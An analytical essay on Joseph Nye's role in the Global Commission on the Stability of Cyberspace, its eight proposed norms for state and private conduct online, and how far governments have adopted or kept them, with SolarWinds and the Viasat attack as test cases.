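# Joseph Nye and the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

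## What was the commission, and what part did Nye play in it?

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace was an independent international body that worked from February 2017 to November 2019 on rules of conduct for governments, companies and individuals online. Its members were mostly former ministers and officials, internet engineers, executives, academics and people from civil society. The commission had no power to bind anyone, and its main product was a list of eight proposed norms on matters such as attacks on the internet's basic infrastructure and on election systems. It published the norms, with advice on adopting them, in its final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019).

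A norm, as the term is used here, is a collective expectation about the proper behavior of actors of a given kind. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2017) takes this definition from the scholars Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis. Norms have no legal force, but a state that breaks one may lose reputation abroad or support at home. Finnemore later became an adviser to the commission.

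Joseph S. Nye, Jr., one of the commissioners, was an American political scientist best known for the idea of soft power, a country's ability to get its way by attraction rather than force or payment. His work on nuclear weapons is more relevant here. In the Belfer Center's *Joseph S. Nye*, he recalls running President Carter's non-proliferation policy from 1977 to 1979. Under President Clinton he chaired the National Intelligence Council and then, in 1994 and 1995, served as assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Joseph S. Nye Jr*. He left the Pentagon to become dean of the Harvard Kennedy School and served until 2004. He wrote about cyber conflict late in his career. *From Nuclear Weapons to Cyber Security* (Carr and Nye, 2019), an interview about his career, lists a 2010 paper on cyber power and a 2011 article on what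 nuclear history could teach about cyber security. Nye died on May 6, 2025, aged 88, according to the Weatherhead Center's *In Memoriam* (2025).

### The UN talks

In the late 1990s Russia proposed a UN treaty to ban electronic and information weapons, propaganda included. The United States resisted. What the two sides could accept was a Group of Governmental Experts, a small panel that reports to the UN Secretary-General, and the first one on this subject met in 2004. On paper the experts were only advisers. Lewis and Kaljurand (2017), in *Finding New Rules for the Stability of Cyberspace*, describe the groups as proxy negotiations, to which countries sent diplomats and not academics. (James Lewis and Marina Kaljurand both sat on the commission.)

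Five such groups had met by 2017. The first failed, which Lewis and Kaljurand attribute largely to American intransigence. The 2010 group set out an agenda for later talks. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law and the UN Charter apply in cyberspace, and in 2015 they agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states, which the UN General Assembly affirmed and the G20 leaders endorsed. Nye thought this a remarkable result, since the work of UN expert panels rarely receives such high-level attention. In 2017 the fifth group broke up without a report. Kleinwächter, in *The Kaljurand Commission*, lists the questions its members could not settle: how international law applies to cyber operations, what counts as a cyberwar, whether a cyberattack can be an act of aggression that triggers the right of self-defense, and how to establish who carried one out.

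The commission predates this failure. When the Dutch foreign minister announced it in February 2017, the fifth group was still at work and had a first draft, though Nye reported the next month that the draft was a long way from agreement. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German commissioner, traces the plan for the commission to soundings that the Dutch government took after a conference in The Hague in April 2015. Nye introduced the commission to newspaper readers in a March 2017 column in Asia Times, where he presented it as a supplement to the UN group.

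The founders thought participation in the UN talks was too narrow. Even after the UN enlarged the group from 15 members to 25, most countries had no seat, and the engineers and companies that build and run the internet had very little voice. According to the history in the commission's final report, the founders believed that good work on norms was suffering because these people neither contributed to it nor accepted its results. They wanted a multistakeholder body, in which companies, engineers and civil society sit alongside people from government, because private firms operate most of the networks that states attack and private analysts are sometimes the first to identify the attacker.

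The breakdown of the UN experts' talks in 2017 left the commission with more to do. The experts had considered a norm protecting the internet's core functions, but not all of them accepted it. Lewis and Kaljurand pointed out that the commission was free to take up the idea, amend it and send it back to governments.

### Members, money and method

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a private Dutch think tank, did most of the early organizing. After running a preparatory session for the 2015 conference, it gathered a first group of backers: Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The EastWest Institute, an American organization that works to prevent conflict, joined as partner in the secretariat. In August 2016 a founding group met at the Harvard Kennedy School and drafted the mission statement and membership requirements.

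Bert Koenders, the Dutch foreign minister, launched the commission at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defense and foreign policy. The February 18 announcement by HCSS (2017) named Kaljurand, a former foreign minister of Estonia, as chair. Her co-chairs were Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India. By the time of the final report, Kaljurand was in the European Parliament, and Chertoff and Reddy were leading the commission.

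That report lists 28 commissioners from 16 countries. Other accounts give 26 or 27, probably because members joined and left. Nine of the 28 were American, two were Chinese and one was Russian. Lewis and Kaljurand acknowledge that it was hard to get such a mixed group to agree on wording. Engineers wanted precise technical definitions, and business people wanted something like a contract, with a clause for every contingency. The diplomats knew that states are often more willing to sign when the wording is a little vague.

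HCSS's *About the GCSC* lists the main funders as the Dutch government, Microsoft, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, the French foreign ministry, the Internet Society and Afilias, a domain name company. Switzerland, Estonia and Japan gave money at a lower tier, and Google appears among the "supporters". Some backers also had people on the commission, including Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president at the time of the launch, and Olaf Kolkman, the Internet Society's chief internet technology officer. This was deliberate, since the commission set out to involve industry. But it meant that Microsoft, which had been publishing its own norm proposals since 2014, helped pay for and took part in work on norms that would affect its products.

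The commission released norms as it finished them. The first, a call to protect the "public core" of the internet, came out in New Delhi in November 2017, and a larger package followed in Singapore in 2018. The members then worked backward from these to a definition of stability, a set of principles, and recommendations. They met alongside conferences run by others, including a hackers' gathering in Las Vegas and an internet governance forum in Kobe, so that outsiders could question them. They also commissioned more than 20 studies and kept a mailing list of over 200 researchers.

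Formal public consultation was more limited. The commission took comments on the Singapore package from December 17, 2018 to January 17, 2019, over the holidays, and on the definition of stability for about three weeks in August and September 2019. According to the final report, it received a little over 23 submissions in total, from organizations as varied as the security firm Kaspersky, the digital rights group Access Now and Israel's National Cyber Directorate.

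### Nye's documented part

Nye was among the first commissioners HCSS announced in Munich. That July he was scheduled to join five colleagues on a panel at Black Hat, the Las Vegas security conference, according to HCSS (2017). Most of his publicly recorded activity, though, was writing.

Nye's March 2017 column mentions the commission in one sentence and otherwise discusses whether norms can restrain states at all. A year later, in *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?*, Nye (2018) described it as one of several bodies proposing norms, alongside Microsoft and the Chinese government. His fullest account is *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (2019), a column in The Strategist from the month after the final report. In it he goes through all eight norms and makes only a modest claim for the commission, that it "helped to nudge the process forward".

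Nye's working paper of March 2017 is more suggestive. It lists topics the new commission might take up, including protection for the internet's core functions, supply chain standards and the treatment of election systems as protected infrastructure. All three later became subjects of commission norms, and Nye wrote the list before the first full meeting, in Tallinn in June. But he may only have been reporting an agenda that others had set, since by his own account some states were already proposing a norm on the internet's core at the UN.

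The only direct testimony about Nye's influence comes from Alexander Klimburg, who directed the commission's secretariat. In HCSS's *In Memoriam Joseph S. Nye Jr* (2025), Klimburg calls Nye the "heart and soul" of the commission and credits him with helping to shape the initial proposal and recruit commissioners. Klimburg was a friend writing soon after Nye's death, so his praise deserves some discounting, but his claims are specific and he was in a position to know. Nye also had a tie to the EastWest Institute, the other half of the secretariat, which identified him as a member of its advisory group when it reposted his *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?*.

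It is a reasonable guess that Nye attended the founding meeting in August 2016, which took place at the school where he taught and had once been dean. His attendance would fit Klimburg's account, but the final report names none of the participants, and no public list of them seems to exist. Nye had a dry view of this kind of influence. *Joe Nye and the American Century* (Robertson, 2024) quotes a line from Nye's memoir that compares an outsider offering ideas to a government with someone "dropping pennies into a deep well" who now and then hears a splash or only imagines one.

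### The regime complex

The final report cites a paper that Nye wrote in 2014 for a different commission with a similar name. The Global Commission on Internet Governance began work in January 2014 under Carl Bildt, the Swedish foreign minister, and reported in 2016. Two think tanks ran it, Chatham House in London and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada. It covered the future of internet governance broadly, including access, privacy and human rights, whereas the later Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace kept to international peace and security. The membership list that CIGI (2014) published at the launch includes Nye, Chertoff, Reddy, Anriette Esterhuysen and Marietje Schaake, who all later joined the second commission. Bildt became an adviser to it.

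In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014), Nye tried to map who governs what in cyberspace. Political scientists use "regime" for a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern one area of international affairs and form some kind of hierarchy. A regime complex is a set of loosely connected regimes. Nye placed cyber governance in this category, somewhere between a single legal instrument and scattered arrangements with no common core.

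Domain names are a well-governed part of cyberspace. For a web address to lead to the same site everywhere, everyone has to rely on the same directory. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit under American law, coordinates that directory. Governments could advise the organization but not vote. Although many of them resented the arrangement, it was a coherent regime with a clear hierarchy and a narrow job.

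Nothing comparable exists for content. Western governments use "cyber security" to mean the safety of networks and data, while Russia and China talk about "information security", which includes censoring material that democratic constitutions would protect. These aims differ so much that there is hardly a common rule to enforce.

Nye concluded that progress on the first kind of issue was possible without waiting for the second. In his 2018 column, he applied this lesson to the commission's work. China wanted recognition of each state's right to control content on its territory. Nye argued that this need not conflict with a norm protecting the public core, because the norm covered whether the network connected, not what people sent over it.

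The final report uses the same pair of examples, contrasting well-developed institutions for domain names with deep disagreement over content, and cites the 2014 paper in a footnote. The sentences just before this sound even more like Nye. They say that societies can take decades to build governance for a disruptive technology, with nuclear weapons as the leading case, and they date the importance of cyberspace from the late 1990s. Nye had made all these points together in his March 2017 paper, in similar words, and he often made the nuclear comparison.

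So either Nye or someone who knew his work drafted that page, and we can't tell which from the resemblance. The report lists its commissioners without crediting passages to any of them, several had served with Nye before, and Klimburg had worked with him in 2014. If anything, the footnotes are weak evidence that he didn't write it. One gets the title of his paper slightly wrong and uses "regime complex" to mean an early stage of governance, whereas Nye meant a type of structure, which he thought might be sturdier because it was loose. Another places the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 60 years before the report. The treaty dates from 1968, as Nye had written two years earlier, and the mistake would be odd for the man who once ran American non-proliferation policy. But someone on the staff may have added the notes to a text he wrote.

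## What do the eight norms require?

The commission's first norm protects the public core of the internet, the infrastructure the whole network depends on. It drew more outside attention than the other seven norms and has the most heavily qualified wording.

### Where the public core norm came from

The idea is older than the commission, whose final report names the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders as an early proponent. Broeders led a study for the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which the council presented in March 2015 to Bert Koenders, who later launched the commission. In the book version, *The public core of the Internet* (2015), Broeders argues that the internet's main protocols and infrastructure are a global public good that benefits everyone and that countries can preserve only by cooperating. He wants governments to treat them as a neutral zone and stop interfering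 with them for national ends. His examples of interference go well beyond sabotage to include censorship through the domain name system, back doors in commercial products, and the stockpiling of software flaws.

Broeders did not define the public core precisely. In *Defining the protection of 'the public core of the internet'* (2017), a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, he explains that he kept the concept minimal so that as many states as possible could support it. One could define the core by listing its parts or by describing the functions to protect. The second approach emerged at a 2016 workshop held by the Dutch foreign ministry, where participants spoke of protecting the "general availability and integrity" of the internet's forwarding and naming functions. The commission's norm uses almost the same phrase.

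On November 21, 2017, the commission published its *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017) in New Delhi. It asked governments and everyone else neither to carry out nor to "knowingly allow" conduct which "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity of the public core". A footnote gave routing, domain names, certificates and cables as examples. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, endorsed the principle but found the term a little vague. (EFF is a digital rights group, and one of its board members, Jonathan Zittrain, sat on the commission.)

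The commission defined the public core more fully in Bratislava in May 2018. For the *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018), a working group asked experts to rate types of infrastructure from zero (unworthy of special protection) to ten (essential to protect). Every type scored between 6.02 and 9.01, so the survey gave the commission little reason to leave any out. The commission settled on four groups, and the final report listed six.

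The final report also dropped the opening words of the 2017 norm, "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations", without giving a reason. Those words would have helped a state to argue that some other right, such as self-defense, overrode the norm. The later wording is therefore a little stricter, but the commission added an explanation that leaves room for limited operations.

### What counts as the core

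The first of the six groups is packet routing and forwarding. Data crosses the internet in packets, which routers pass from one network to the next. The commission includes in this group the core routers of major networks, the exchange points where networks meet, and their shared protocols. The Internet Society's *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* adds that the core also includes intangible things, such as the state of the global routing table, which holds shared information about which paths lead to which addresses. Someone can damage this information without breaking any equipment. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom changed its routing information to block YouTube at home. As Broeders and Sukumar (2024) recount in *Core concerns*, networks elsewhere adopted the change and YouTube became inaccessible worldwide.

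The second group is naming and numbering systems. The domain name system turns a web address into the numeric address that computers use, and registries make sure that no two networks claim the same numbers. The third group, cryptographic mechanisms, lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website and not an impostor's. This group includes encryption keys, the organizations that vouch for websites, the services that keep computers' clocks accurate, and password managers.

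Transmission media are the cables on land and under the sea, along with wireless and broadcast links. Cables that serve only one company's customers don't count. Software means the programs that run the core or that a large part of the public uses, including the systems that deliver updates. The last group is data centers, including their security systems and communications links.

This list is much broader than Broeders's minimum. It includes password managers, which the internet would keep running without, and it sets no minimum size for data centers. The commission adds that the list is incomplete and may grow. Since the list excludes so little, the norm is limited mainly by how it describes the forbidden conduct.

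### When an operation breaks the norm

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Pakistan Telecom meant to block one site in one country, so on a plain reading its mistake would not have broken the norm, however far the effects spread. Broeders and Sukumar read the text more strictly and think it rules out substantial damage even when the effects abroad are unintended. Their reading fits best when an attacker meant to do damage and hit more than the target.

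"Substantially" sets a threshold, but the commission gives no figure for it. For "general availability", the commission says the conduct must have a substantial impact on the general population. This repeats the word that most needs explaining, but it shows that the test is the effect on people, not the importance of the machine. The commission does not define "integrity". In computer security it usually means that data is correct and nobody has tampered with it, so a system can keep running and still lose its integrity.

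Because the norm covers those who "knowingly allow" an attack on the core, a government breaks it if it learns of such an attack from its territory and could stop it but does nothing. A government that is unaware of an attack does not break the norm and has no duty under it to look for one. Even with this limit, the norm goes further than some states accept as law. According to Broeders and Sukumar, the United States, Britain and New Zealand dispute that international law contains a general duty to stop harmful cyber operations from one's territory.

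Suppose a state disables the domain name servers that a whole region relies on, and millions of people can no longer reach their banks, hospitals or government offices. The operation breaks the norm because name servers belong to the core, the damage is deliberate, and the effect on the general population is substantial. If a criminal group did the same from another country, and that country's government knew and let it continue, the government would break the norm too.

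Now suppose an intelligence service secretly enters one name server and changes the answers the server gives to a single foreign official, so that the official's traffic passes through a computer the service controls. This is also deliberate and interferes with the core, but it passes the test because nobody else notices any difference. It may still break the law of the country where the server is located.

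Real attacks can fall between these two. In 2016 attackers took the American domain name company Dyn offline, severely disrupting Amazon, Netflix and Slack. Many people lost services they used, but the internet as a whole kept working. The commission's definition does not make clear whether that is a substantial impact on the general population.

### Is the room for limited operations a loophole?

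The commission openly permits operations like the one against the single server. It writes that states supporting the norm may still act against the core, as long as the purpose and scope are limited and the general population feels no substantial effect.

One objection is that intelligence services can still use the core to spy, and each government decides, usually in secret, whether its own operation is small enough. Small operations also add up. Broeders and Sukumar warn that rerouting traffic for surveillance erodes trust in the internet even when everything still works. In his 2015 book, Broeders counted back doors and corrupted protocols as damage to the core in themselves, so the commission's norm allows some of what he wanted to stop.

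The reply is that the states with the strongest cyber forces would reject a wider norm. According to Broeders's Observer Research Foundation brief, they reason that a state puts itself at a disadvantage if it gives up such operations while its rivals continue. He thought this shortsighted, because a race to build offensive capabilities leaves everyone less secure, but he still recommended a minimal norm. In their later article, Broeders and Sukumar interpret the words "intentional" and "substantial" as acknowledging that many states will allow military and intelligence operations that use the core.

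The reply is convincing on espionage. No major power is likely to promise to stop spying through the internet's infrastructure, and a norm against it would probably have been ignored. The reply is less convincing as a defense of the vague threshold, since a government accused of something like the Dyn attack could deny that the damage was substantial. Broeders answers that diplomats can work with loose terms. The UN experts never defined "critical infrastructure" in their 2015 report, and he expected real events to clarify the meaning over time.

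Broeders also answers the objection that cables and servers stand on some country's soil, so that country shouldn't have to accept limits on what it does with them. He compares the core to the Rhine. Each stretch of the river belongs to the country it runs through, but the countries along it have agreed to limits because poison dumped upstream flows down to the others.

### The other seven norms

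Several of these norms concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability may be accidental or planted. A botnet is a large group of devices on which someone has installed software, without the owners' consent, to use the devices' computing power or connections together.

| Norm | Whom it binds | What it forbids or demands | What it leaves open |
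|---|---|---|---|
| Election infrastructure | States and non-state actors | No cyber operations meant to disrupt the technical systems behind a vote | Propaganda, leaks and other ways to influence voters |
| Tampering | States and non-state actors | No interference with products during development or production, if it could substantially harm stability | Altering a few devices for military espionage or a criminal investigation |
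| Botnets | States and non-state actors | No mass takeover of the public's devices | Planting software on the devices of specific adversaries |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | States | A public procedure for deciding when to reveal flaws, with disclosure as the default | Keeping some flaws secret |
| Duties of developers | Makers of products on which stability depends; all actors must share information | Put security first, take reasonable steps to avoid serious flaws, fix later ones promptly and openly | Flaws that reasonable care would not have caught |
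| Basic cyber hygiene | States | Laws and other measures that ensure basic precautions | Which standard to adopt |
| Offensive operations | Non-state actors; states must prevent and respond | No offensive operations by private actors | Defense inside one's own network; operations by states |

The election norm is the only one that uses "must not". The 2018 version, which appears in the papers for ICANN's *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, used the milder "should not". (ICANN is the non-profit that coordinates domain names.) The norm is also stricter than the public core norm because it sets no threshold of damage. An operation intended to disrupt voter rolls, voting machines or the software behind them breaks it even if the attack fails. But the norm covers only technical systems. Nye conceded in The Strategist that it would not prevent everything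 that happened in the 2016 US election, though he thought it drew "some bright lines". Lawyers disagree about whether such election interference breaks international law, and the commission avoided the question by calling the interference intolerable either way.

The tampering norm covers sabotage before a product or an update reaches its users. An agency might insert a flaw into a chip design, for example, or secretly remove a security feature from an update. A change violates the norm if it "may" substantially harm stability, even if it has not yet done any damage. Companies have duties too, and the commission expects them to refuse government requests to weaken a product. At a public session in June 2019, Bill Woodcock, one of the commissioners, said that the norm was aimed particularly at states that tamper with technology companies, according to Digital Watch's *Global commission on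 stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework* (2019).

The botnet norm covers devices already in people's homes and offices, such as televisions, thermostats and medical equipment. The commission worried about the owners of these devices as well as the targets of attacks. A family whose television is used in an attack on a foreign power grid could face liability or, in a conflict between states, reprisals. The 2018 text protected "others' ICT resources" (information and communications technology), but the 2019 text protects only those of "the general public". The change makes the norm consistent with the commission's explanation, which already allowed the authorities to plant software on the devices of particular adversaries.

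A government that discovers a vulnerability can tell the manufacturer, who can then repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it against criminals and enemies. Nye wrote that hoarding such flaws "poses a risk to all". Under the norm, each state should publish a procedure that weighs users' security against the needs of police, spies and diplomats, and should start from a presumption of disclosure, but hoarding is not banned. The United States already had such a procedure. Because individual decisions may stay secret, outsiders can check that the procedure exists but can hardly tell whether the presumption has any effect.

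The norm on developers applies to companies directly. It requires reasonable care rather than perfection, since the commission accepted that complex software will always contain flaws. The norm's last sentence gives "all actors" a duty to share information about vulnerabilities. That fits poorly with the disclosure norm, which lets states withhold some of that information, and the commission does not reconcile the two.

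Cyber hygiene means routine precautions such as installing updates. Nye compares it to vaccination, because it removes the easy targets that attract attackers. The commission pointed to existing standards, including those of the Australian Signals Directorate, instead of writing its own list of precautions. It also asked states to help poorer countries adopt such measures.

### What was new compared with the UN norms

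The commission meant to supplement the eleven UN norms of 2015, so it did not address several matters that those norms already covered, such as helping a state under attack and protecting computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents.

Under one of the UN norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The commission doubted that this protected the public core, because many people take "critical infrastructure" to mean power, communications and banking. The UN norm also applies only when a state's act is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state can respond that its operation was lawful. The commission's public core norm has no such condition.

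The UN list does not mention elections, so it protects a country's election systems only if that country classes them as critical infrastructure. The United States did so in January 2017, but other countries may not. The commission's norm protects every country's elections in the same way.

The commission's norm on supply chains is more precise than the UN's. The UN experts asked states to take reasonable steps to ensure the "integrity of the supply chain". The commission banned tampering during development and production, and applied the ban to companies and individuals as well as governments. It was also more precise about vulnerabilities, asking for a specific procedure with a default, whereas the UN text encourages responsible reporting of flaws. The commission also has a norm on botnets, which the UN list does not mention.

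The commission's norms differ most from the UN's in who has duties. All eleven UN norms address states, but only two of the commission's eight, those on disclosure procedures and cyber hygiene, address states alone. In extending duties beyond states, the commission had in mind law-abiding companies in areas where the law has no rule or is slow to change. Its main example was hacking back. It did not expect to reform criminals, reasoning that people undeterred by the threat of prosecution were unlikely to obey a norm.

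### The case against hacking back

A company hacks back when it responds to an intrusion by breaking into the attacker's systems, perhaps to delete stolen files or shut down the computers involved. Supporters call this active cyber defense and argue that companies need it because governments cannot protect them. Many countries forbid it. In others the law neither prohibits nor authorizes it, and when the commission reported, a few governments were considering legalizing it.

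The commission's most practical argument is that private counterattacks can harm bystanders. Attackers often route their operations through other people's computers, so a company that strikes back at the apparent source may harm a cloud provider's customers or a hospital's patients. The owners of those systems, or their government, may then see the counterattack as a new attack and respond to it. The commission also warned that a state that permits private attacks may be held legally responsible for them. International law treats private actors who work on a state's behalf as its agents.

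Nye compares hacking back to privateering. Governments once licensed private ships to attack their enemies' trade, but stopped when they found that privateers could draw them into conflicts they did not want.

The commission lets a company defend itself as it likes inside its own network. If the company acts outside that network, the commission counts the operation as offensive, whatever the motive, though the commission admitted that its definitions needed more work. It reserved such operations for states partly on the principle that only states may legitimately use force. The danger to bystanders does not fully explain the restriction, since a government agency can also strike the wrong computer. Under the norm, governments should stop private counterattacks, but they are not obliged to pursue the original attacker on a victim's behalf, which leaves the companies' original complaint largely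 unanswered.

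## Why did Nye prefer norms to a treaty, and have the norms worked?

Nye's two objections to a cyber treaty, both in his 2019 column in The Strategist, were that nobody could verify it and that it would quickly become obsolete. He said little more about obsolescence, which is easy to foresee because cyber tools change faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, but he said much more about verification.

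### The trouble with a treaty

Inspectors can count missiles, but a cyber weapon is code, and the same program might test a company's defenses, copy a ministry's files or prepare an attack on a power station. Nye (2021), in *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs 'Drunken Party' Approach*, summarizes the American position that often only the user's intent separates a weapon from a harmless program, and outsiders cannot know that intent.

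In his 2017 working paper, Nye concluded that governments should agree to forbid certain targets instead of trying to ban weapons. Such norms are easier to verify because an attack on a hospital, for example, has visible effects, and nobody has to search a state's computers beforehand. The victim still has to work out who did it, which can be hard.

The argument is weaker as an objection to treaties in general, though, because a treaty could also list forbidden targets. One of Nye's favorite examples of reputational pressure is the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with almost no verification, under which members can do little more than report a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union cheated on it, but Nye still thought the convention had made such weapons less attractive to own, because a state now has to develop them in secret and faces wide condemnation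 if the secret gets out. If he was right, poor verification alone can't rule out a cyber treaty.

Politics was at least as big an obstacle. According to Nye, the United States saw Russia's proposed treaty as an attempt to limit American capabilities. His more careful claim, made in The Strategist and repeated in Project Syndicate's *Joseph S. Nye, Jr. Says More…* (2020), was that a binding treaty was "premature as the next step". Norms were a middle course between a rigid treaty and doing nothing, and governments could adapt them as the technology changed.

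### Why would a state keep to a norm?

No court or police force enforces a norm, so Nye had to explain why a government would let one constrain it. The 2017 paper gives three reasons: fear, reputation and domestic pressure. By 2019 he had added coordination and was describing fear as the need to manage uncertainty.

Coordination is the simplest reason for states to follow a norm. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it accepts the convention's 12-mile limit on territorial waters because every navy benefits from knowing where the limit is. Nye thought the domain name system worked the same way, since a state that wrecks the internet's address book loses its own connections too.

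His example of uncertainty comes from the 1950s, when American commanders treated small nuclear weapons as ordinary equipment. In 1954 and 1955 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that he would need them to defend the French at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, and some islands near Taiwan. Eisenhower refused, partly because he feared unpredictable consequences. This caution grew over the following decades into a norm against using any nuclear weapons. Cyber operations are unpredictable too. In 2017 Russia attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that wiped computers and spread far beyond its targets, costing companies more than $10 billion by some estimates.

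Reputation matters because a state known for breaking taboos loses soft power. Domestic pressure works more slowly. Campaigners persuade the public, as they did over the slave trade, until ignoring the norm hurts leaders politically at home. Businesses can also push for rules, and Nye hoped cyber insurers would. He expected such pressure to be weaker under authoritarian governments, though not absent.

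These reasons don't support all of the commission's norms equally. Coordination is a strong reason to protect the public core, but a government that already has good reason to leave the core alone hardly needs a norm. Norms are needed more where an attack would benefit the attacker, such as an attack on another country's election or a rival's software suppliers. In those cases, restraint depends mostly on reputation and domestic opinion, and Nye says domestic opinion has the least force in authoritarian states.

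### The nuclear comparison

Nye answered those impatient for progress by arguing that states had been just as slow to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The first attempt failed in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for UN control of nuclear energy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, followed in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Nye dated the cyber problem from the late 1990s, when economies began to depend on the internet. By that measure, cyber cooperation in 2017 was about where nuclear cooperation had been in the mid-1960s.

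He told the same story in his 2018 column and in a podcast that year, CyberWire's *Establishing international norms in cyberspace*. In the podcast he mistakenly dates the test ban to 1962, though his own working paper gives the correct year, 1963. When the interviewer objected that almost anyone can get into cyber conflict, whereas few can build a nuclear bomb, Nye agreed. "The technologies are totally different," he said, adding that cyber technology had brought far greater benefits. He claimed only that societies need a similar amount of time to adjust to something so disruptive.

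Two cases can't establish a normal pace, and the second was unfinished when Nye compared them. The result also depends on the starting date. Nye had a reason for choosing the late 1990s, but he also wrote that cyberattacks go back to the 1980s, and counting from then would make cyber diplomacy look much slower. His other examples took longer. The ban on using biological weapons dates from 1925, but the convention against possessing them didn't take effect until 1975, and the norm against slavery took many decades.

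Time may not have been the main cause of cooperation on nuclear weapons. The test ban came the year after the Cuban missile crisis, which Nye himself mentions and which had frightened both governments. Nothing comparable has happened in cyberspace. If states need a scare before they cooperate, the number of years it took in the nuclear case is little help in predicting when they will cooperate in cyberspace.

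The comparison also looks worse for cyber than it did in 2017. In 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic weapons. It is now about 28 years since Russia proposed a cyber treaty, and no global treaty limits what states may do to each other's networks. In his 2022 comment for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nye extended the two decades to "two to three". I think the comparison still shows that slow progress by itself doesn't prove failure, but it doesn't show that the norms will succeed either. Nye warned in the working paper that norms have no fixed timetable and can go backward when relations between states turn bitter.

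### What governments have endorsed

Governments have put parts of the commission's work into several official texts, though usually in a softer form.

French President Emmanuel Macron issued the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, a year before the commission's final report. By February 2021, 79 states had backed it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*. Russia, China and the United States were not among them, though the United States joined later that year. The commission also signed the call and, in *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, counted six of its own norms in the text.

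That count is generous. The French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call* repeats the commission's wording on the public core almost exactly, opposes hacking back and supports cyber hygiene. But the commission asked states not to attack election systems, whereas the signatories agree to strengthen their "capacity to prevent" foreign interference, which is a promise to improve defenses. The signatories encourage responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities but don't say how a government should decide which ones to keep secret. Botnets don't appear at all. The whole list comes under a general statement of willingness to work together, so a state can sign without promising to give up any operation of its own.

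The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) is binding law, and its preamble repeats Broeders's description of the public core as a global public good. The EastWest Institute's *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* presents this as an adoption of the commission's norm. The institute was part of the commission's secretariat, so it had an interest in the claim. But the act's operative article only requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to help governments and EU bodies develop policies to protect the core. The act does not forbid attacks, and it leaves defense and national security to the member states. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing the whole act (*The Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026).

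Two UN bodies reported in 2021. One was a working group open to all member states, which Russia had suggested after the experts' failure in 2017. Its report reaffirmed the earlier norms, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*, and Nye called the report "somewhat anodyne". The other was a sixth Group of Governmental Experts, with members from 25 states, including Russia, China and the United States.

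The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) went further toward the commission's position. Its examples of critical infrastructure include electoral processes and the technical infrastructure "essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet", neither of which was in the 2015 norms. The quoted phrase is very close to the commission's, so the commission likely had some influence, although similar wording predates the commission. The experts also suggested that states consider legal frameworks for handling vulnerabilities, which is close to the commission's disclosure norm.

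This was progress, since Russian, Chinese and American experts all accepted the wording. But each state still decides which infrastructure is critical, and the norm against damaging it covers only acts that break international law.

### Two operations measured against the norms

Endorsement is easy to count. It is harder to tell whether a state has broken a norm, as two Russian operations since 2019 show.

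In 2020 American investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to network software from an American company, SolarWinds. Thousands of customers across the US government and private business installed the updates, which gave the attackers a way into their computers, though the attackers spied on far fewer of them. This looks like a breach of the tampering norm even if, as Russia's defenders could say, nothing stopped working. The norm also covers potential harm, and people who can't trust updates may stop installing them. Its exception for altering a few devices is hard to apply to an update sent to thousands of customers. The operation is a less obvious breach of the UN's supply chain norm, which does not directly forbid states to tamper.

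In the second operation, on February 24, 2022, attackers disabled modems on a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Customers in Ukraine and several EU countries lost their connections. The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia that May. Satellite links can belong to the public core, and the damage was deliberate. But the attack hit one company's network and the internet as a whole kept running, so it probably fell below the commission's threshold of substantial damage to general availability.

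The victims have a better case under the UN norm on critical infrastructure, because the experts list telecommunications as an example. Russia could answer that Ukraine's armed forces used the network, which made it a lawful target in wartime. That defense is weaker for the outages in countries that were not at war.

So the first operation probably breached one commission norm, and the second probably breached a UN norm but not a commission norm. Neither case is clear-cut, partly because the norms are vaguely worded.

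There is some evidence of restraint. Nye observed that states have mostly avoided attacking the domain name system, apart from a few cases in which hackers abused it to reach particular targets. But states have reasons to avoid that even without a norm. A better test is the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to spy for commercial advantage, because China had to give up something profitable to keep it. Private security companies reported that China kept the pledge for about a year. Nye noted that trade relations were getting worse at the time, which may explain why the pledge lapsed and suggests that the norm held only while relations were good.

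### Do unpunished violations empty the norms?

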